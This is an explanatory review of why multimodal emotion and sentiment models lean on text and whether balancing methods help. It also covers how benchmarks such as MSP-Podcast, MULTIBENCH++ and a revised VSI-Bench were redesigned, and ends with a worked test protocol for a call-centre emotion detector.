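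where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ is roughly constant. With $q=3$, a branch that responds twice as strongly improves four times as fast, so a small lead soon becomes a large one. For each class, one signal wins and the other branch stays close to its random starting point. A stronger feature makes winning more likely, but the weaker signal can also win if its starting weights happen to suit the feature.

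The network still fits its training data perfectly. Its error on new data is about

$$p_1\mu_1 + p_2\mu_2$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that signal $i$ wins and $\mu_i$ is how often that signal is too weak. If text is too weak in 2% of clips and voice in 10%, and text wins 80% of the time, the joint network's error is 3.6%. A text-only network would do better, with 2%. A network that had learned both signals fully might fail only when both were weak, which would be 0.2% of clips if the weaknesses were independent.

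Theorists have also studied linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies and adds. Joint training of these networks can begin with a phase in which they learn from only one signal. The deeper the layer at which the signals meet, the longer this phase lasts. If the network has more weights than it needs to fit the data, its reliance on one signal can become permanent.

Other papers explain the problem differently. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) proves, in another simplified model, that joint training learns fewer features from each signal than separate training does. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) attributes the loss of a signal to neurons that mix features from several signals after fusion.

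These results predict an advantage for whichever signal is strong and quick to learn, which need not be text. In sentiment analysis, that signal is usually text, partly because developers often represent the words with BERT, a pretrained model.

### Multimodal language models start from text

Models that answer questions about sound or pictures usually become biased towards language in a different way. Developers take a language model trained on text and attach an encoder, which turns sound or images into numbers, and a connector, which converts those numbers into a form the language model can process. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the text used to train the language model far outweighs the paired data used to connect images to it.

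The training task can add to the bias. *Multimodal View Training* (2026) uses speech and images to improve a text model. The encoders and the language model stay frozen while the connectors learn to reproduce a sentence from a spoken or pictured version of it. This task rewards a connector for conveying the words, but not for conveying an angry tone, which does not help it reproduce the sentence.

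In *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, Billa (2026) tested whether such models lose information about the voice or fail to use it. The speech model Ultravox identified the emotion in CREMA-D clips 17.3% of the time, about as often as random guessing among six options would. A simple classifier given the numbers from Ultravox's last layer was right 55.7% of the time. Billa then fine-tuned the language model to name emotions, without changing the encoder or connector. Ultravox's accuracy rose to 61.8%, while the simple classifier's rose only to 63.2%.

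Most of the information was therefore present before the extra training. However, some of the improvement in the model's answers may have come from learning the task's format, and the simple classifier apparently trained on other clips of the same actors.

Billa compares the language model to a receiver designed for one type of transmission that now gets another. A second experiment, on Qwen2-Audio, fits this comparison. Removing five directions unlike text, which held 97.6% of the variation in the connector's output, reduced the model's prediction loss by 0.1%. Removing five text-like directions, which held only 1.8% of the variation, raised the loss by 1.0%. Both changes are small, but they show that the model depended more on the text-like directions. Billa also proves a limit on how much information such a model can extract, though the limit is too loose to predict an actual score. All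 five models in the study have only 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Other researchers have looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs parts of its input. *MaLoRA* (2025) argues that attention handles images poorly because their internal representations differ from those the language model learned on text. *When Language Overrules* (2025) found that text received more attention per token, or unit of input, than images, video, sound or sensor readings. Repeating non-text tokens without adding content increased the imbalance, and compact descriptions of graphs reversed it. But attention is a weak measure of how much a model relies on an input. An image may become hundreds of tokens that mostly show background, and a model that uses the image well would give little attention to most of them.

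Models do not always favour text, either. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave 13 models a written passage and an image of another passage that supported a different answer. On one of the two datasets, eight of the 13 changed their overall preference when the order of the passages changed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B strongly favoured whichever passage came second, while two older LLaVA models favoured the text in both orders. The images contained only writing, so the experiment tests whether models prefer typed text to pictured text, not whether they prefer words to faces or voices.

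### Balancing methods and a 2026 comparison

If fast learning by one branch causes the problem, slowing that branch might help. Peng and colleagues do this with a method called OGM. At each training step it estimates how much probability each branch alone gives the correct answers. If $\rho$ is the stronger branch's total divided by the weaker one's, OGM multiplies the stronger branch's updates by

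$$k = 1 - \tanh(\alpha\rho)$$

where the developer chooses $\alpha$. With $\rho=2$ and $\alpha=0.5$, $k$ is 0.24, so the stronger branch learns at about a quarter of its usual rate. OGM-GE also adds random noise to the updates, which its makers expected to help the model on new data.

Three later methods use other signals. AGM estimates each branch's contribution with a method based on Shapley values. PMR compares each clip with a typical example of its class and changes the penalty to help the weaker branch. ReconBoost trains the branches in turn, so that each can correct the others' errors.

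*The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2026) compared all four methods on CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI. Every method used the same small network, which had one recurrent branch per signal and concatenated the branches' outputs before the final layer. The inputs were fixed BERT features for text and standard measurements of the voice and face. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method and averaged its accuracy over five runs with different random seeds. Scores differ so much between the datasets because the comparison used three sentiment classes for CMU-MOSI and seven for CMU-MOSEI.

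| Training method | Sound and video, MOSI | Sound and video, MOSEI | Text and video, MOSI | Text and video, MOSEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain concatenation | 54.93% | 32.55% | 74.35% | 43.99% |
| Branches trained alone first | 51.46% | 32.55% | 75.72% | 45.22% |
| OGM-GE | 52.48% | 32.40% | 73.50% | 43.58% |
| AGM | 53.73% | 32.71% | 74.61% | 44.15% |
| PMR | 51.52% | 32.44% | 75.51% | 44.29% |
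| ReconBoost | 47.29% | 33.14% | 74.79% | 44.78% |

No balancing method beat plain concatenation in all four columns. PMR had the largest gain, 1.16 points for text and video on CMU-MOSI, or about eight test clips, but it lost 3.41 points on the same dataset with only sound and video. Only ReconBoost worked with all three signals. It scored 75.09% on CMU-MOSI, against 74.87% for concatenation, and 44.42% on CMU-MOSEI, against 44.46%.

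The gains also depended on the optimiser. For text and video on CMU-MOSEI, ReconBoost led concatenation by 0.79 points with Adam but trailed it by 0.09 with SGD, an older and simpler procedure. Training for longer did not help OGM or OGM-GE. The averages come without a measure of how much the five runs varied, so the small gains could be chance, though small real gains are also possible.

Training each branch alone before joining them did better than every balancing method whenever the input included text. With all three signals, it beat concatenation by 0.78 points on CMU-MOSI and 0.19 on CMU-MOSEI. Joint training may therefore leave these networks slightly undertrained. The extra training may also have improved the text branch, in which case the gain has little to do with balance.

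Balancing has done better in studies of other tasks. *AIM* (2025) reports that every balancing method it tested beat joint training on CREMA-D and two sets of action videos, and that its own method raised accuracy on CREMA-D by 13.85 points. *Balance-aware Sequence Sampling Makes Multi-modal Learning Better* (2025) also found large gains over plain fusion for most methods, including on datasets with text.

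A difference in inputs could explain part of this disagreement. According to *GeoBalance* (2026), the setup from *BalanceBenchmark* uses full image-recognition networks for the sound and video in CREMA-D, but ready-made features for CMU-MOSEI. Undertraining does more harm to a network that has to learn its own features. Kaffeza and colleagues' results therefore apply to small models with fixed features, and balancing might help more if developers trained the encoders too.

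The more favourable results also have weaknesses. Peng and colleagues split CREMA-D at random, so their test set included actors who also appeared in the training set. *GeoBalance* starts from branches already trained on single signals, so showing that its balancing helps requires a comparison with plain joint training that starts from the same branches.

### Why fast learning is a poor measure of usefulness

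Kaffeza and colleagues argue that balancing methods wrongly use how fast a branch fits the training data as a measure of how much it helps produce correct answers on new data. A branch can fit quickly because its signal is informative, because it memorises examples, or because it learns a spurious cue.

Kaffeza and colleagues tested this on two artificial tasks, each with a fast and a slow signal. In the first, the fast signal was also useful on new data, and OGM-GE lowered test accuracy from 99.2% to 97.4% by suppressing it. In the second, the fast signal predicted the answer only during training. OGM-GE suppressed it again, which they call appropriate, but test accuracy was 10.1% with or without the method.

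A third task required both signals. A hidden switch determined which signal contained the answer for each example, and a model could infer its setting only by combining the signals. Plain fusion scored 88% and OGM scored 76%. Neither signal was useful alone, so OGM could not detect from their training losses that they were useful together. Across 17 methods and seven real datasets, *BalanceBenchmark* also found that a more even contribution from the signals did not guarantee better performance.

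On the real sentiment data, however, training loss was a fairly good guide to how much weight to give text and video. Kaffeza and colleagues froze the branches of a trained model and tried different overall weights for each on CMU-MOSI, this time with two sentiment classes. Weights based on training loss gave 80.03% accuracy, and weights chosen on separate validation data gave 79.88%. The best weights, chosen using the test answers, gave only 80.18%. Text both learns faster and is more informative in this dataset, so a method that can't distinguish learning speed from informativeness can still choose good weights.

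The researchers see more room for improvement in choosing weights separately for each clip. With all three signals, the best single set of weights gave 79.88% on CMU-MOSI. Picking whichever weights gave the right answer for each clip raised this to 88.57%. No real system should be expected to reach this upper limit, because the choice used the correct answers, and with several sets of weights to try, some clips will come out right by luck.

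### When relying on words is correct

One objection to balancing is that a model should rely on the words if they carry most of the information. In *M2Lens*, a tool for explaining sentiment models, Wang, He and colleagues (2021) treat dominance by one signal as one of three ordinary relations between signals, along with reinforcement and contradiction. The dominant signal can vary between clips, from a nod to a sentence, for example.

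A small calculation shows how far correct reliance can go. Suppose half of all clips are positive, a verdict from the text is right 85% of the time, and a verdict from the voice is right 60% of the time, with independent errors. The best way to combine them is to weight each verdict by its log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.73 \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} \approx 0.41$$

The text outweighs the voice whenever they disagree, so a perfectly trained system would always follow the text and score 85%, the same as it would without sound. Forcing it to weight both signals equally could only lower that score.

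The voice becomes useful when the words leave the sentiment unclear. If a clip's words make "positive" only 55% likely, their log-odds are 0.20, and negative evidence from the voice should change the answer. How much using sound improves results on a dataset therefore depends on how many of its clips have ambiguous words. The reviews in CMU-MOSI may include few such clips.

### A test for undertraining

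A low contribution from sound fits either explanation. So does an audio loss that barely falls during joint training, which Kaffeza and colleagues saw in a typical run on CMU-MOSI. With one addition, the frozen-branch test that Peng and colleagues used can help separate the two explanations.

A developer would first train a network on sound alone, tuning its settings separately. They would then freeze the joint model's audio branch, train a new classifier on its output, and compare this classifier with the sound-only network on unseen speakers. Finally, they would combine the separately trained audio branch with the text branch, adjust only the final layer, and check whether accuracy on new clips improves over the joint model. Repeating this last step with the joint model's own audio branch would serve as a control, since refitting the final layer could itself improve accuracy. The accuracies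 in this table are invented.

| Sound alone | Joint model's audio branch | Effect of substituting the separately trained branch | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 55% | More accurate than the control | Undertraining that costs accuracy |
| 75% | 55% | No better than the control | Undertraining, but the text already covers what the sound adds |
| 55% | 55% | No better than the control | The sound features add little |

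The last step matters because a joint model's audio branch may have specialised in clips where text alone gives the wrong answer. Such a branch would score poorly on its own but still help the joint model. The third row also does not prove that voices are uninformative. To conclude that, the developer should first repeat the test with features from a large pretrained speech model.

Multimodal language models need a slightly different comparison, between what a simple classifier can find inside the model and what the model answers. Billa's results, 55.7% for the classifier and 17.3% for the model's answers, suggest a failure to use the voice. Reliance on more informative words cannot explain this failure, because the words in CREMA-D do not indicate the emotion.

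### What happens when the inputs change

A system that rightly relies on words in clean video reviews can make mistakes by doing the same on phone calls. Suppose transcription errors reduce the accuracy of its predictions from text from 85% to 55%, while its predictions from voice stay at 60%. If the system still follows the text, it will score five points lower than if it followed the voice. But if the line is noisy and the transcript is good, relying on text protects the system from errors caused by the noise.

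If the audio branch is well trained, a developer can correct the weights with a modest number of labelled calls. These have to come from actual use, because validation clips from the original dataset would favour the old weights. If the audio branch is undertrained, changing the weights only gives more influence to a poor signal, and the developer has to retrain the branch. Undertraining may therefore do almost no harm on the original benchmark but serious harm once the transcripts get worse.

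Spurious cues in the text can also limit what a network learns from the images. A sarcasm detector that has learned to count hashtags, for example, may have stopped learning from the images because the hashtags were enough to predict the right answer. When users stop adding hashtags, the detector has little else to use. Slowing the text branch during training would not reliably prevent this, as the artificial task with the misleading fast signal showed. Removing the cue from the training data, or adding examples in which it predicts the wrong answer, would push the network to learn other cues.

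## Redesigned benchmarks and what each redesign achieves

Researchers have tried to repair the tests as well as the models. Some have replaced acted speech with natural speech, some have compared methods on many more datasets, and some have deleted questions that a model can answer from the text alone. A redesign is better judged by whether it changed what it was meant to change, such as the score a model gets without the picture, and whether the new scores are a better guide to performance in use. Lower scores alone don't show that a test has improved, because harder questions of any kind lower scores.

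### How MSP-Podcast selects natural speech

MSP-Podcast was built to give speech-emotion research recordings of people who were not acting. Its final release, described in *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025), took ten years to build and contains 409 hours of English speech from more than 3,600 speakers. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) calls it the largest speech-emotion dataset.

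The team used 6,007 podcasts, talk shows and lectures whose licences allow copying and editing. Software cut the recordings into turns by a single speaker. The team kept turns of 2.75 to 11 seconds, because raters need some context to judge an emotion, but the emotion may change during a longer turn. It dropped turns with fewer than five words, with more than one voice, or with music for over half their length. It also dropped turns in which the speech was less than about 30 times as powerful as the noise (a signal-to-noise ratio below 15 decibels). In earlier years the filters also removed telephone-quality sound.

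Millions of turns passed these filters. The team expected most to be neutral, so it ran many emotion-recognition models over them and picked turns that the models rated as emotional or as examples of a rare emotion. A trained listener then rejected any with remaining faults, including swearing, and at least five people rated each of the rest. Only 28% of the turns in the release are labelled neutral.

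Choosing turns this way may favour speech that resembles acting. Some of the models were trained on acted datasets, including CREMA-D and IEMOCAP, so they could have missed anger that doesn't sound like an actor's. Busso and colleagues used many different models to reduce this risk. Comparing the selected turns with a random sample from the same podcasts would show how much of this bias remains.

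MSP-Podcast is much closer to everyday speech than RAVDESS, but it is still quite different from a phone call or a private conversation. Podcast speakers usually know they have an audience, and someone chose to publish the recording. The dataset's filters would remove a call in which the caller swears, talks over the agent or stands beside a busy road. The dataset also presents each speaking turn on its own, whereas a caller's mood may become clear only after several minutes.

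### What the 2025 challenge tested

*The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*, by Reddy Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025), summarises a competition based on MSP-Podcast that attracted 93 teams. In one task, systems chose among eight emotions, and in the other they predicted people's ratings of valence, arousal and dominance. The test speakers did not appear in the training data.

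The test set had 3,200 clips, 400 for each emotion. The organisers kept the labels secret and let teams submit results only once a week (Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues, 2025, *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*). Both rules limit adaptive overfitting. The organisers supplied no transcripts for the test clips (Jon, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *MATER*), so a system that used the words had to recognise them first, as it would on a call.

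*MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) won the first task with 14 combined models, 12 of which used both sound and text. It had a macro-F1 of 0.432 and an accuracy of 43.2%, compared with 0.329 and 35.6% for the organisers' baseline. Guessing would give an accuracy of 12.5%.

The gain over the baseline is clear progress, since both systems were scored on the same clips, but people still do better. Busso and colleagues report a kappa of 0.51 among raters on this test set, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the raters' votes were spread evenly over the eight emotions, two raters would choose the same emotion about 57% of the time. The winning system matched the raters' joint label less often than that.

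Progress since the previous year is harder to measure because the 2024 challenge used a different test set. Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) report in *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* that the best macro-F1 in 2024 was about 0.35. *MSP-Podcast SER Challenge 2024* (2024) describes that year's test set as 2,347 clips from 187 speakers. Some of the difference in scores may therefore come from the clips.

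Teams in the second task were scored by the concordance correlation coefficient,

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2\,s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar x - \bar y)^2}$$

where $x$ is the system's predictions, $y$ is the average human ratings, $s_{xy}$ is their covariance, and $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are their variances. It is 1 only if every prediction equals the rating, so a system loses points for predictions that are consistently too high or too close to the middle of the scale. The winners, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, averaged 0.608 over the three ratings, only slightly above the baseline's 0.580.

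Two systems scored lower on the official test set, whose labels were hidden, than on their teams' own test sets. MEDUSA's macro-F1 fell from 0.472 to 0.432, and fourth-placed MATER's fell from 0.449 to 0.410. Both teams had used their own test sets to choose models, which probably explains part of the drop, though the official clips may also have been harder.

Audio also mattered more in this test. On CMU-MOSI, a model given only audio did little better than guessing, but Jon and colleagues found that audio features were more useful than text features in both tasks. The MSP-Podcast raters listened to the clips, so they could judge the voice as well as the words. However, pretrained speech models also pick up some of the words from the audio, so this comparison does not measure how much tone of voice contributes.

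Giving each emotion the same number of clips made the test less representative of real-world use. Jon and colleagues drew these balanced test samples from a development set in which about 29% of clips are neutral and about 1% show fear. In one experiment, they replaced the single label on each training clip with the distribution of raters' votes. This raised one model's accuracy from 37.7% to 42.9% on the balanced samples but lowered it from 52.0% to 47.1% on the full development set.

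Both winning teams trained at least partly on balanced data, which suits a balanced test. A company that used such a system on calls would probably have to adjust it to expect far more neutral speech. The test also leaves out clips on which raters reached no agreement. Feng and colleagues report that such clips make up about 19% of the training data.

The challenge is a harder and more natural test than acted speech. But none of these papers tests the competing systems on phone calls, so the challenge provides no evidence yet that its ranking is a better guide to which system would do best in a call centre.

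### Thirty-seven datasets in one benchmark

Xue and colleagues instead widened the range of tests with MULTIBENCH++, which combines 37 existing datasets: seven from remote sensing, nine from medicine, 12 on emotion and social media, and nine on other tasks, such as recognising food from a photograph and recipe text. They used it to compare 11 ways of combining signals, five older and six newer. They kept the training procedure the same, tuned the settings automatically and ran each method three times per dataset.

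Xue and colleagues report that the newer methods gave the highest accuracy on 26 of the 37 datasets. Their tables, which use measures other than accuracy for a few datasets, show that three of these were ties with older methods, so newer methods won outright on 23 datasets and older ones on 11. The newer methods have only a modest advantage, because six of the 11 methods are new and picking winners at random would put a new method first on about 20 datasets.

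The best method depended heavily on the dataset, and ten of the 11 methods came first or joint first at least once. Logit summation, one of the simplest forms of late fusion, won most often, on seven datasets. It trains a separate classifier for each signal and adds their outputs.

Xue and colleagues do not report how similar the rankings were, but a rough comparison can be calculated from their scores. MELD and IEMOCAP both contain emotional dialogue, yet the Spearman correlation between the method rankings on the two datasets is only 0.22. It falls to −0.43 without two methods that did badly on both datasets. Chance could explain much of the reordering, because eight of the remaining nine methods scored within a point of one another on IEMOCAP.

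Some datasets barely distinguished the methods. Every method's accuracy was between 97.77% and 97.86% on a set of skin-lesion images, and between 90.03% and 90.07% at predicting deaths in intensive care. Xue and colleagues call these tasks saturated. Scores this close could also mean that every method almost always gave the more common answer, which accuracy alone cannot rule out.

These results are a good reason not to choose a fusion method by its score on one or two datasets. But the benchmark still uses IEMOCAP's actors and MELD's sitcom scenes, so its wider coverage doesn't make the emotion tests more like real calls. A customer would learn more from the score on the dataset most like their own material than from an average that gives satellite images as much weight as speech.

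### Training a text-only model on the test

In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that designers go beyond an ordinary text-only baseline by checking what a model could learn from patterns in the test itself. They intend this as an audit before the benchmark is released, not as a way to train models for use.

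They split the test questions at random into five parts. The language model Qwen2-7B trains on the text and correct answers of four parts, then answers the remaining part without seeing any pictures. After five rounds, each question $x$ has a bias score $s(x)$ from a model that did not train on it. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability the model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it gives partial credit for a close answer. If $s_0(x)$ is the same model's score before this training, its average gain over $n$ questions is

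$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \left[s(x) - s_0(x)\right]$$

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (objects and distances in videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench (counting, position and depth in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar (questions chosen to need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
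| MMMU (college-level subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains use questions generated from templates, which left regular patterns in the answers. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". Among CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, 64 mention books, and books are the correct answer in 60 of them. The size of the CV-Bench gain is uncertain, since repeated runs gave gains of about 13 to 18 points.

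Qwen2-7B learned these patterns from the correct answers to other test questions, which a model under evaluation should never be given. The 17.9 points therefore do not measure how inflated published scores are. But a model can also learn these patterns from training data made with the same templates. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 such questions about other rooms. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 points without it, so most of the improvement did not require the video.

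Training a model on a test's text can fail to reveal that many questions are answerable without images. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image, yet training on the test's text barely changed Qwen2-7B's score. Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mostly relied on knowledge from its original training. A designer who ran only the training check could wrongly conclude that MMMU's questions need their images, so the ordinary baseline of testing models without images is still necessary. Removing the 100 MMMU questions with the largest gains also had no clear effect. One model's advantage from seeing the images rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range produced by removing 100 random questions.

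### What changed in the revised VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues then revised VSI-Bench by removing 2,768 of its 5,130 questions, using filters they wrote by hand for each type of question. The table shows how this affected the results of the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B.

| Version | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Revised | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

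The score without video fell by 12.7 points and the score with video by 8.4, so the revised test depends more on the video. Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference between the two scores at 12.4 points on average, which shows that the effect came from which questions the team removed.

The effect was large for only two of the seven models tested, the ones that had scored highest without video. The ranking by scores with video changed little. InternVL3-9B rose from fifth to third, and the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings is 0.89. As with MMGist, removing questions that models could answer from text alone corrected the models' scores more than their ranking.

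Some text cues remain in the revised test, where the fine-tuned model scores 32.0 without video, compared with 20.3 before fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues also did not repeat their audit after removing questions, although the removal can create new patterns among those left. The choice of questions to remove also depends on the auditing model. When they used Llama 3 instead of Qwen2, only about 60% of the 1,000 most suspicious questions were the same.

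*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) introduces VAD-R, a benchmark that tests whether a model declines to answer when a photograph does not contain the necessary information. He and Chen filtered the benchmark for shortcuts. A small classifier given only the question and answer options could tell answerable from unanswerable questions 90% of the time on an earlier test of the same ability, but 48% of the time on VAD-R, about the same as guessing.

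To achieve this, He and Chen discarded all but 1,852 of their 30,386 machine-written candidate questions. The 48% is partly a result of that filtering, which used a similar classifier based on the same model, so a different model might still find cues.

VAD-R also changed the prompt. Earlier tests offered "unanswerable" as an option or asked directly whether a question could be answered, while VAD-R gives models only the photograph and the question, as a user would. When He and Chen asked eight open models directly, the models identified 78% of the unanswerable questions on average. With only the photograph and the question, they declined to answer 11% of them. This change in wording took almost no extra work and made a bigger difference than most of the filtering described here.

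### When a better diagnosis is a worse forecast

One VSI-Bench filter considered how close an object's size was to the average for its type. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench are about 90 cm along their longest side and vary little, so a model can guess the answer. Researchers need dishwashers of unusual sizes to test whether a model can judge size from a video. But most people who ask a household assistant about a dishwasher have an ordinary one, so the guess is nearly right for them. A test made up mostly of unusual objects would underestimate how often the assistant helps.

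The same conflict affects any test that keeps only items requiring every signal. Such a test diagnoses an ability better but may predict performance in use less well, since words alone are often enough there. The conflict also arises in VAD-R, where half of the questions are unanswerable, compared with 77 of 626 (12%) that could not be answered from the picture in the diary study of blind people's photographs.

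Suppose a call centre tests two systems for detecting dissatisfied customers. In 90% of its calls, the words alone are enough to tell. In the other 10%, a listener needs both the words and the voice, for example when a customer says "that's just great" in a flat tone.

| | Words are enough (90% of calls) | Words and voice needed (10%) | Usage-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 94% | 40% | 88.6% |
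| System B | 88% | 70% | 86.2% |

The usage-weighted score is the average accuracy across the kinds of call, weighted by each kind's share of all calls. For System A this is $0.9 \times 94 + 0.1 \times 40 = 88.6$. The diagnostic score is the accuracy on calls that need both signals, where System B leads by 30 points. System B would rank first on a benchmark containing only those calls, although System A makes fewer mistakes in this call centre.

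System B would make fewer mistakes than System A if more than one call in six needed both signals. In every 100 calls at the current mix, System A makes 5.4 errors on the easier calls and 6 on the harder ones, while System B makes 10.8 and 3. System B would still be cheaper if an error on a harder call costs the company more than 1.8 times as much as an error on an easier one. The company can't choose between the systems from either score alone.

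The company can get both the diagnostic score and the usage-weighted score from one test set. In a random sample of 1,000 calls, only about 100 would need both signals, so System A's diagnostic score would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points. If the company instead tests 500 calls that need both signals and 500 that don't, that margin falls to about 4 points. It can then weight the results by each kind's true share of calls to get the usage-weighted score, whose margin stays at about 2 points.

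This requires first sorting a larger random sample of calls to estimate the shares and find enough hard cases. One group of raters could read the transcripts and another could listen to the calls. The voice probably matters in calls where the two groups disagree.

### A test protocol for one use

The same call centre illustrates how to build a test around a particular use. The company should first write down what will happen when the system raises an alarm, who will act on it and the consequences of each kind of mistake. If a supervisor can review 20 calls a day, for instance, the company needs to know how many of the 20 calls the system rates highest are from dissatisfied customers, which overall accuracy does not measure.

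It should then sample customers at random, and a few calls from each, rather than take whichever calls are easiest to export. Calls from one person resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of calls from different people. With $n$ calls in total, $m$ from each customer, and a correlation $\rho$ between errors on calls from the same customer, the sample is worth about

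$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent calls. If $\rho$ is 0.2, ten calls from each of 100 customers are worth about 357. The company should also record whether each customer used a mobile, a landline or an internet connection. If one type is rare, it can sample more of those customers and reduce their weight in the overall score.

The test should use the calls as the system would receive them, with their hold music, silences, interruptions and original sound quality. Each system should produce its own transcript. A separate run with accurate manual transcripts is still useful, because the difference between the two scores shows how much speech recognition errors affect performance. The test should also keep calls on which raters disagree and record all the votes.

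Besides splitting the data by speaker, the company should hold out entire sources for testing. If it has four call centres, it can tune the system on three and test it on the fourth. If it plans to use the system next year, it can tune on older calls and test on the newest. Someone outside the development team should hold the labels and limit how often the team can request a score, as the Interspeech organisers did.

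The test report should give the overall result, along with the number of calls and the margin of error for each device, language and noise level. It should also include sensitivity, specificity, the text-only score and the diagnostic score. A low score on 15 landline calls may be due to chance, but it is a reason to collect more of them. User logs can then show whether people act on the alarms and which kinds of calls the test omitted.

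The company will have to refresh the test as products, customers and phone systems change. It could add new calls every three months and keep testing one unchanged version of the system. If that version scores 85% on last year's calls and 80% on this year's, the new calls are harder or their labels are less reliable. Without this comparison, the company might blame a new version of the system for a drop caused by the new calls.

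### Consent, cost and label quality

MSP-Podcast avoids many legal problems by using recordings licensed for sharing. About 91% of its podcasts have a licence that requires little more than crediting the source. But some guests may not have expected strangers to label their emotions, even if the licence allows copying. People may also change their minds about publishing. When Busso and colleagues tried to check missing licence details for 40 podcasts, the recordings were no longer on the website.

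Private calls raise harder problems, because the customers did not publish them and each recording includes both the customer and the agent. Removing names from a transcript does not make a voice anonymous, and disguising the voice could remove the signal the system is supposed to use. A company can instead keep the recordings on its own computers, run outside developers' systems there and release only the scores. Other researchers then cannot inspect the calls for labelling mistakes or spurious cues, so an independent auditor should be allowed to.

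Asking for consent can also skew the sample, since angry customers may be more likely to refuse. The company could check for this by comparing customers who consent with its whole customer base, using records it already has, such as call length and the number of formal complaints. If the groups differ, it can give more weight to the kinds of customers who are underrepresented in the sample, though this won't correct for differences it hasn't recorded.

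The amount of work a redesign takes varies widely. The full text-only audit of VSI-Bench took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor, so designers have little excuse for omitting it. MSP-Podcast required 1.45 million sets of ratings. A test for one company can be much smaller, but if five people each listen to 1,000 four-minute calls, they will still need about 333 hours in total.

Paid ratings can be unreliable, even in large numbers. Around September 2021, Busso and colleagues noticed that online workers were accepting their tasks instantly and sometimes labelling every clip in a batch "happy", which suggested that they were bots. They removed 430 workers and about 45,000 sets of ratings, then hired students. In the end, 75 students produced about two-thirds of all the ratings.

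The students received weekly reports on how well they agreed with one another. Those with low agreement had to practise on clips they had labelled differently from the others, and saw the others' answers afterwards. This probably reduced careless mistakes, but it may also have taught some students to give the usual answer when they had heard something different. Higher agreement therefore does not prove that the labels are closer to what the speakers felt.

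A call centre can ask customers a short question after the call, such as whether the problem was solved or how they feel about it. Their answers would provide labels that no listener can. Many people won't reply, and some will rate the outcome, such as a refund, rather than the conversation, so the company should keep customers' answers separate from the raters' labels and score systems against both.
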